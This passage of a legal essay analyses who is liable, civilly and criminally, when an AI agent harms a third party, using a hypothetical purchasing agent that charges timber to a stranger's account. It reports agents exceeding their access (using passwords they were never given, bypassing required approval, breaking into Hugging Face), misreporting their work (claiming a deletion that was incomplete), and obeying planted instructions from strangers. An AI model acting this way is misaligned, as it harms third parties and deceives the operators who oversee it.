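The counterargument is that a crude program could take the same steps by trying every password it finds, without representing whose they are. Still, an agent's conduct is better evidence than its written reasoning. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had actually influenced their answers. Conduct is probably good enough evidence for a civil claim, where the joinery only has to show that its account is more likely than not, but criminal intent is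 harder to prove.

German law avoids part of this difficulty. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm that a worker unlawfully causes, whether or not the worker was at fault. But the section refers to a person, and the employer is not liable if it proves that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. A German furniture firm might therefore win by showing that it had picked a reputable agent and checked its orders.

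### Is breaking into an account part of the job?

Suppose an agent told to buy supplies uses a stranger's account to do it, which the firm never wanted. Under section 7.07, that alone does not put the act outside the scope of employment, because the agent was still trying to buy the supplies and had no purpose of its own. Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that a computer will not go off on a frolic of its own except in science fiction. Telling the agent never to use other people's accounts would not protect the firm either, just as written instructions did not protect the bus company.

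Foreseeability supports the same conclusion. The agent in IMDA's discussion paper that released a software fix without the required approval was also getting around an obstacle to finish its task. An operator who has heard of such cases can foresee that an agent might do this again.

The argument against liability is that breaking into an account is a different kind of act from placing an order. Some states still follow an older test, from the second Restatement, based on whether the employee was doing the kind of work they were hired to do. Companies expect a purchasing clerk to order the wrong screws now and then, but not to impersonate another business. The result depends a good deal on how a judge describes what happened. "Finding another way to place the order" sounds like part of the job, and "using a stolen password" does not. Under section 7.07, the first description should probably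 prevail, because liability there depends on whose purpose the act served.

Cheong and colleagues think the scope-of-employment test does not work at all for AI agents. Courts often find that conduct fell outside the scope of employment because of human failings such as drunkenness or a personal motive, and AI agents have none of these. If so, nearly everything an agent does while working on its task would be within the scope, and the operator would be liable for almost any tort. Such a rule would be harsh, but courts could apply it easily enough, and it would give operators a strong reason to limit what their agents can access.

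The test is hardest to apply when a stranger takes control of the agent. Cheong and colleagues describe experiments in which one agent disclosed 124 emails, containing bank details and medical records, because someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. Another followed hostile instructions planted in a shared document and attacked other agents. An employee who takes a bribe to leak files is no longer serving the employer, while one who falls for a trick is still doing the job, only badly. The AI agents look more like the tricked employee, since nobody paid them and they had nothing to gain. Their operators would then have to pay for harm that a stranger prompted, though the operators gave the agents access to the emails.

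### What scholars take from agency law

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask what engineers can do about each. They do not want courts to apply it directly to software, and they see limits in it because software cannot consent to the relationship and does not fear penalties. Much of their answer concerns APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A shop decides which requests its API will accept, so an agent cannot buy anything from the shop without its cooperation. They would also train AI agents in the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first. They find this duty missing from computer science's usual account of agents.

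Their confidence in APIs is reasonable for ordinary shopping, but an API would not have protected the joinery, because the wholesaler's site did cooperate after receiving a valid password. They also expect that developers can require an agent to report to its user and leave it little room to disobey. But Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names when it had removed them from one file and still had them in the current session.

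Kolt likewise uses agency law as a lens, and expressly does not examine its direct application to AI agents. Agency law provides terms for familiar problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or delegates its work to others. Kolt finds its limits in enforcement. Pay does not motivate an AI agent, fines do not deter it, and it may work too fast for anyone to monitor. The law's incentives are also meant for agents who could do the job properly but would rather serve their own interests, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence.

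Kolt borrows two other liability rules from the Restatement. A principal is liable for torts that it authorized or later ratified, and for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Both rules depend on something the principal did, unlike respondeat superior. Kolt doubts whether the usual limit to foreseeable harm suits agents that behave so unpredictably, and suggests asking instead which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. In the joinery's case these might be different companies, because the furniture firm could have restricted the agent's access but the developer probably has more money.

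Cheong and colleagues are the most skeptical. Besides pointing to the missing two-party relationship, they argue that AI agents cannot fulfill the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that human agents owe their principals, and that liability cannot deter the agents themselves.

These are good reasons not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer or a broker, but they are much weaker reasons to reject respondeat superior. The duties protect the principal, not a stranger such as the joinery. A disloyal or incompetent employee can make an employer liable just as a loyal one can. The rule also puts pressure on the employer, so it does not depend on deterring the employee, who often could not pay a large judgment. The furniture firm has money to lose even though its agent does not. Cheong and colleagues agree that the intuition behind the rule is sound, because liability should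 fall on whoever can best manage the risk, but they suggest pursuing it through new rules, such as strict liability for defined kinds of harm.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American case on agency law and AI concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software without success, and was often rejected within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

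Federal employment discrimination law applies to employers, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. The laws on age and disability discrimination have similar provisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Mobley's main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed over the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, whose software took part in the decisions by recommending some people and turning others away. By contrast, Lin explained, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer made the decision.

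The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. The ruling does not hold that software can be a legal agent. Workday faces direct rather than vicarious liability because the statutes cover agents by name. Chang, who defends the ruling, ends with the line "The algorithm was always the agent," but the essay's legal argument is about the vendor.

Mobley has won several procedural rulings but has not yet proved discrimination. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim on age discrimination. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the claim as open to applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute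 does not let job applicants sue over practices that appear neutral but hurt older people more. In March it asked for permission to appeal early.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the latest version of the lawsuit proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. In September, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, within the next few years.

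Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have taken a similar approach, defining an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even if an automated system makes the decisions. None of this helps the joinery, because general tort law has no provision extending liability to "any agent" of a company.

The leading AI cases against companies all rest on grounds other than respondeat superior. *Moffatt* rested on Air Canada's own negligent misrepresentation, the Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, and *Mobley* depends on the wording of statutes. The six scope-of-employment decisions that Cheong and colleagues list all involve human employees, and the latest dates from 2001. A court that applied respondeat superior to an AI agent would have to depart from the Restatement's position that programs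 are instruments.

### What vicarious liability would need

For respondeat superior to apply to AI agents, a court or legislature would first have to treat an AI agent like an employee, and count its conduct as a tort if the same conduct by a person would be one. The injured person would then need to identify a company with the right to control the agent, and show what the agent was trying to do when it caused the harm. Most of that evidence is in the agent's instructions, permission settings and activity logs, which the operator and its suppliers hold. Cheong and colleagues note that current logs are designed for fixing software faults and often cannot show which company shaped a particular decision.

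The rule also works only if the employer still exists and can pay. When a human employee causes harm and the company is insolvent, the victim can at least sue the employee. If the furniture firm has dissolved and its AI agent is still placing orders, the joinery has lost its only obvious defendant. It might argue that the agent's seller has become the employer, since the seller still runs the software and collects the subscription. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a rented server, the joinery cannot make even that argument. Chang concludes that merely publishing a model does not create an agency relationship with the people who use it.

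## When are developers and operators liable for careless or defective design and use?

The joinery can sue the furniture firm for letting the purchasing agent read its shared files, and the developer for selling an agent that will use any password it finds. These claims come under negligence, which is liability for carelessness, and product liability, which is liability for defective products. Both concern what the firm and the developer did themselves, so the joinery doesn't have to treat the agent as an employee, and a court doesn't have to find that software owed a duty or intended anything.

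### What a negligence claim must prove

A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, explains that defendants breach their duty when their conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

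A duty of care is seldom in doubt when someone is injured or their property is damaged. But American courts generally do not let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence, because a single mistake can cost many people money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles.

This rule could defeat the joinery's claim, however careless the firm and the developer were, because its only loss is a $9,000 bill. Courts make some exceptions, mainly where the defendant was dealing with the claimant or acting for its benefit, but the joinery had no dealings with either company. The rule matters more for agents than for most machines because so much of their work is spending money and handling data. Courts also disagree about whether deleted files count as damaged property.

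### Weighing a precaution against the harm

If the joinery can show that it was owed a duty of care, it must also show that somebody was careless. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Juries rarely hear the formula, but they consider the same three factors.

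Suppose the furniture firm could restrict its agent to the wholesaler's website for $150 a year, including the manager's time and some lost convenience. The restriction would cut the agent's yearly chance of using somebody else's login and causing a $9,000 loss from 5% to 0.5%. Because it would prevent $405 of expected harm a year (4.5% of $9,000) for $150, the firm was careless not to use it.

The manager could also approve every order before it goes through, but that would cost $2,500 a year in her time. If the firm has already restricted the agent, her approval can remove only the remaining 0.5% risk, which is worth $45. The firm can reasonably skip this step, even though it would have saved the joinery.

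The developer's calculation covers all its customers. Suppose it has 50,000, most of whom don't leave passwords where an agent can read them, and its agents misuse a login 200 times a year at an average cost of $9,000 each time. For $600,000 a year, the developer could add a check that stops the agent from entering any password the customer did not supply. If the check would prevent 150 of those incidents, it would avoid $1.35 million of harm, so the developer was also careless not to add it. The check would cost $12 per customer, while the furniture firm would spend $150 on its own restriction.

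These results depend heavily on the probabilities, which I would not expect anyone to know precisely in a real case.

If the firm's risk were 1% and the restriction cut it to 0.1%, the restriction would prevent only $81 of expected harm, and the firm could reasonably do without it. A developer also has more evidence about the risk, including test results and customer complaints from thousands of deployments, while an office manager may know only what she has read in the news. A court could therefore find that the developer should have foreseen the danger but that the firm could not have been expected to.

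To prove causation, the joinery must show that the loss would not have happened without the carelessness and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts usually require only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. If the developer objects that nobody could have predicted the spreadsheet, the joinery may need to show only that an agent blocked from placing an order could foreseeably try a login it was never given.

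### Strict liability for defective products

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes, even if the company took reasonable care. American courts adopted the rule widely after *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a combined saw and lathe and struck the user's head. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

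A product can be defective because the maker built one unit badly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. For an AI agent, the dispute will usually be over design or warnings. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, which courts judge by comparing costs and risks much as in the negligence example. California law is easier for claimants, who can show either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

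Alternative designs are hard to identify inside a language model. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. The article suggests that such systems may not fit the usual analysis, because no particular line of code produces a particular output. This is less of a problem for agents, since much of what makes them dangerous is in the ordinary software around the model. The joinery's expert could point to the missing password check without having to explain why the model chose the spreadsheet.

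### Is software a product?

Strict liability traditionally covers tangible goods, not services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. But the court accepted that flight charts, which pilots use much like a compass, can be products, and it suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do its job.

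Courts have since divided over whether social media is a product. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service. Later that year a federal judge in the same state considered each disputed feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms. This approach suits agents better because one subscription can include a model, a payment tool and a help desk.

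Even if a court treats an agent as a product, strict liability, like negligence, normally excludes purely financial loss. The joinery would have a stronger claim if the agent had sent a toxic solvent to its workshop.

### *Garcia* and the ChatGPT cases

The main test cases so far involve chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave users a right to receive the chatbot's output.

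In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July she refused to allow an early appeal of the ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

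The larger test is in California, where the Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), signed on February 3, brought twelve cases against OpenAI together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge so that the parties do not argue the same points in several courts. The order paused the cases until a judge could take them over and did not decide whether any claim was sound.

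The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing or warnings. They say its defective features include its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its readiness to agree with users. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service," which reopens the question of whether it is a product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that in October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which the group expected to join the proceeding.

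### From chatbots to agents

These cases could settle points that matter just as much for agents, including whether a model is a product and how much testing a careful developer does before release. Causation, though, should be easier for claimants to prove in agent cases. Defendants in chatbot cases can blame the person who acted on the chatbot's words. OpenAI is asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In the joinery's case, the purchasing agent acted on the account directly, with no such person in between.

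Speech defenses are also weaker, because charging timber to a stranger is not much like publishing an opinion or hosting other people's posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for hosting such posts.

In other respects the chatbot cases are a poor guide. Most of the people harmed were using the product themselves, whereas the joinery never used the agent. One exception in JCCP 5431 is the suit by First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions before the killing. The chatbot cases also involve deaths and psychological injuries, so they will not decide who pays for financial losses. And they usually have no operator, because ChatGPT's users deal directly with OpenAI. The furniture firm chose its agent's task and permissions, so the developer can try to blame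 the firm.

Lawsuits by eight state attorneys general may provide a closer test. They sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and that Iowa brought a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

### How companies and courts divide the cost

Suppose a jury found the furniture firm 60% responsible for the joinery's $9,000 loss and the developer 40%, making their shares $5,400 and $3,600. In California, each would be liable for the joinery's whole financial loss, so the joinery could collect $9,000 from either one. In many other states, it could collect only each defendant's share, and would lose $3,600 if the developer could not pay. If the joinery had been careless with its own password, a court would reduce its award.

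A defendant that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the other, but contracts often change this. Software sellers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year, which for a $40 monthly subscription is $480. The joinery never signed that contract, so the limit does not affect its claim. But if the firm paid the full $9,000 and the limit covered its claim against the developer, it would get back $480 instead of $3,600. It would bear almost 95% of the loss even though a jury had found it 60% responsible. A small operator probably cannot negotiate better terms.

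There are few precedents on how to divide responsibility for an AI agent's acts. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

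### California Civil Code section 1714.46

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." Baker Botts, a law firm, dates the section to January 1, 2026. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that have varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, so it includes agents.

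A plaintiff must still prove duty, breach, causation and harm, or a product defect, because the section does not itself make anyone liable. The section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also preserves every other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity."

So the furniture firm could not deny responsibility on the ground that the agent chose the joinery's login by itself. It could argue that a reasonable small business would not have foreseen the danger, that the developer was more at fault, or that the joinery should not have shared its password. It probably could not ask the jury to assign part of the blame to the agent, because the agent is neither a person nor a legal entity.

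The barred argument, "the agent did it by itself," may be hard to distinguish from the permitted one, "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it," because both can rest on the same evidence. The bill contained only the definition and the ban when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in May 2025. The committee quoted another analysis, which expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. That expectation no longer holds because the final law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

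TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed a theoretical defense that no one appeared to have used in California. The committee was right about the text, but the section may still matter in practice. Plaintiffs suing over the 2026 Hugging Face breach rely on it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

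The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Member states must apply the directive from December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The EU's 1985 rules still govern earlier products.

Manufacturers are strictly liable if a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale, including those caused by its failure to supply a necessary security update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service takes on the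 manufacturer's liability.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person.

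Developers have a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defense. A developer might try it when an agent does something no test had revealed. The developer's own ignorance would not be enough, because the standard is the general state of knowledge.

Even so, the directive would not help the joinery. Only individuals can claim under it, and they can claim for death, physical or psychological injury, damaged property, or lost data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A family could therefore claim the cost of restoring photographs that its household agent deleted, but a business could not claim for deleted customer records. Businesses rely instead on contracts and each country's tort law. The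 European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Several members of Congress have proposed rules that would put this into practice.

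The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. They would also be liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous, even if they had "exercised all possible care."

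Several of the bill's provisions suit AI agents. It defines a product's design to include unexpected skills and behaviors, so a developer would struggle to argue that an unplanned ability fell outside the design. It counts financial loss as harm, which would remove the joinery's biggest obstacle. A court could also sometimes infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong.

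An operator would be liable under the bill only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer could not be held accountable for the harm. The furniture firm would probably not be liable under the bill, although the joinery might still sue it for negligence under state law. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, which could make the $480 limit unenforceable.

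According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill's last action was its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to clarify developers' liability for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. As a discussion draft, it is at an earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act.

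Other senators would keep a standard based on care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The draft might displace section 1714.46, depending on its final wording.

### Should reasonable care be a defense?

In the earlier example, the developer's password check prevented 150 of 200 incidents. The other 50 still cost $450,000 a year. If no other worthwhile precaution exists, nobody has been careless, so the victims bear that loss under negligence law. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the $450,000 and could recover it by charging each of its 50,000 customers $9 more a year.

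Strict liability would put the cost on the people who benefit from the agent, whereas the joinery gets nothing from the furniture firm's cheaper purchasing. It would also affect how many agents people use. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence gives people a reason to be careful but not to do less of a risky activity, because careful people pay nothing for the accidents that remain. Strict liability would also encourage research, because a developer that pays for every incident has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of. Under negligence, a court can call a developer careless only for omitting a precaution that somebody can identify.

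Strict liability also spares victims a difficult investigation into what a developer knew and tested. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law."

Critics of liability worry most that it will deter innovation. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argues that current rules already do so by exposing developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, PYMNTS reports. Her RISE Act would give developers immunity in some professional settings if they disclosed information about their systems. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this kind of exchange a "carrot" and liability a "stick." Immunity may encourage companies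 to be open, but it leaves injured people to bear their own losses.

Another objection is that developers do not control how people use their agents. If the developer paid for all the harm, the furniture firm would have no financial reason to spend $150 restricting its agent, even though that would prevent $405 of harm. Developers might then withdraw useful features from everyone. They also receive only part of the value their products create, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage products whose benefits exceed their costs. One large judgment could also bankrupt a small developer.

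The problem with operators can be solved fairly simply by keeping them liable for their own carelessness and dividing the cost accordingly. The worry about innovation is harder to assess without knowing how much harm remains after reasonable care. If that harm comes to $9 per customer, strict liability would hardly change the market. If it includes a small chance of a $10 billion disaster, the developer could not pay for it, and strict liability would do less than its supporters hope. The case for strict liability is strongest where an agent harms a stranger, who had no chance to refuse the risk or negotiate over it. It is weaker where the agent only costs its own customer money, because the customer can choose another product or ask for a right to a refund in the contract.

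### What these claims need

A claimant needs a developer or operator to sue, and a loss that the law compensates. In negligence, the claimant must also show what precaution was missing and why a reasonable company would have taken it. To do so, the claimant may need a court that can order the developer to disclose its test results and incident reports. Under strict liability, what the developer knew matters less, but the claimant must still trace the harm to a particular product.

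These claims concern what people did before the harm, so an injured party can still bring them after the operator has disappeared. If the furniture firm has dissolved and its agent is still ordering timber, the joinery can sue the developer for selling an agent without a password check, or perhaps for letting it run indefinitely without anyone confirming that they still want it.

The claims are much weaker if an unknown person downloaded an open-weight model and built the agent privately. The model's developer would argue that the safeguard was missing from software it did not write. In Europe, the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An American claimant would have to persuade a court that publishing the model was careless and that the person who built the agent is not solely to blame.

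## Can anyone be punished when an agent breaks the law without being told to?

If a human buyer at the furniture firm had logged in as the joinery and ordered $9,000 of timber, a court could have sent the buyer to prison. Negligence and product liability claims can only make a defendant pay, and a company that earns more from its agents than it loses in lawsuits may just keep paying. Prosecutors and regulators can threaten prison, fines larger than the victim's loss, and orders to change how a company works. But prosecutors usually have to prove what a defendant knew or wanted, and nobody at the furniture firm knew about the order until Monday.

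### Why most crimes need a state of mind

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man who had gone deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan took three tons of rusting bomb casings and sold them for a profit of $84. A jury convicted him of taking government property. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether the man honestly believed the Air Force had abandoned the casings.

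Lawyers call the guilty state of mind *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text that many states have drawn on for their criminal law, ranks four kinds. The office manager would act *purposely* if she wanted the agent to get into the joinery's account, and *knowingly* if she was practically certain that it would. She would be *reckless* if she was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and took it anyway, and *negligent* if she missed a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Negligence is often enough for a civil claim but seldom for a serious crime, because punishment carries blame and the threat of prison cannot deter somebody who does not know she is breaking the law.

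Legislatures make exceptions, mostly for food, drugs and pollution. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after rats contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. He had told employees to deal with the problem, but he had the authority to make sure they did.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

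The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, is not one of these exceptions. Its broadest offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years in more serious cases such as hacking for financial gain. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorized.

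One part of the CFAA has a recklessness standard, as *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out. But that standard applies to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Negligence does not make someone a hacker, according to the essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws. He meant it to spread quietly, but it crashed computers at universities and military sites. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access. The government did not have to prove that he also intended the damage. Morris could not have listed the machines his program would enter, so a defendant can evidently be guilty without choosing each victim.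 But he wrote his program to break in, whereas nobody designed the purchasing agent to do that. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, writes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

### When the operator knew, suspected or had no idea

Suppose first that the office manager tells the agent to log in as the joinery and order the timber. This case is easy because she intended the access, and it doesn't matter that software typed the password. Federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes another to do what would be a crime if she did it herself. Because she wanted $9,000 of timber at the joinery's expense, prosecutors could add fraud charges. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes a federal appeals court's similar position that an AI agent cannot violate the hacking law but the person using it might.

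A June 2026 executive order told the Justice Department to prioritize enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully and then use the data for an unlawful purpose, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. Charging the developer as an accomplice is much harder because, as Just Security explains, accomplices must generally intend to further the crime. Developing a tool that thousands of customers use for ordinary purchases, such as hinges, is poor evidence of that intent.

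Now suppose the manager never asks for anything illegal but ignores clear signs that the agent may break the law. In September she notices that it has used another customer's login to get around a rejected order. She leaves it running with the same permissions, and in October it uses the joinery's login. She was probably reckless. But if the agent had previously misused a login after only one of forty rejected orders, she was far from practically certain it would happen again, so it is hard to say she accessed the joinery's account intentionally. If it had done so after each of the last four rejections, a jury might well infer that she was counting on it to do so again.

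The manager would be in more trouble if she had switched off the agent's login alerts because she preferred not to know. Courts treat such willful blindness as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Repeated incidents prove a developer's recklessness more easily than its intent. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say that it did not know they might. This argument is stronger in one way against a developer, because with about 200 misused logins a year, the purchasing agent's developer could be practically certain that some agent would misuse a login next month. But criminal law normally requires knowledge of something more specific than a statistic.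 Prosecutors do not charge a carmaker with knowingly killing people, even though it is practically certain that people will die in its cars next year.

In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the person behind an AI agent to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Nelson considers the owner responsible because they knew the tiger could hurt someone, even though they did not want it to. This is a good argument for civil liability, but under the CFAA a prosecutor would have to show that the person behind the agent meant it to do what it did.

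Even recklessness can be hard to prove. Cohen and colleagues suggest that disabling safeguards could be a basis for liability, and OpenAI had removed some of its models' guardrails before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Above the Law replies that removing guardrails is the standard way to test what a model can do, much like a crash test, and that OpenAI had tried to keep the models contained. That argument is persuasive for the first such test but weakens each time a company runs another with the same containment after a breach.

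In the last version, the manager restricts the agent to the wholesaler's website, checks its orders daily, and has never heard of an agent misusing a password, but the agent finds a way around the restriction. The manager has committed no crime and was probably not even negligent. If the developer tested the agent properly and found nothing, it has committed no crime either. Few people would want to imprison anyone, yet what the agent did to the joinery would be a felony if a person had done it.

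One solution would be to rely on the agent's own purpose, since it was certainly trying to get into the account. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* rejects treating the model as having the intent, because that would in effect make it a legal person. This is a sound objection to convicting the model. It is a weaker objection to a new law that punished a company for its agent's purposeful acts, but the CFAA is not such a law.

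A person can also become criminally liable after the agent has acted. If the manager discovers on Monday that the agent is still logged in as the joinery and lets it carry on, the access from then on looks like her choice. If she knows where the timber came from and builds kitchens with it, she may be guilty of a property crime even though nobody told the agent to place the original order.

### How prosecutors convict a corporation

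Because a corporation has no mind, American prosecutors have for more than a century convicted corporations based on their employees' intent. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction after two of its managers paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Under respondeat superior, as applied to crime, a corporation is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if a written policy forbids the conduct.

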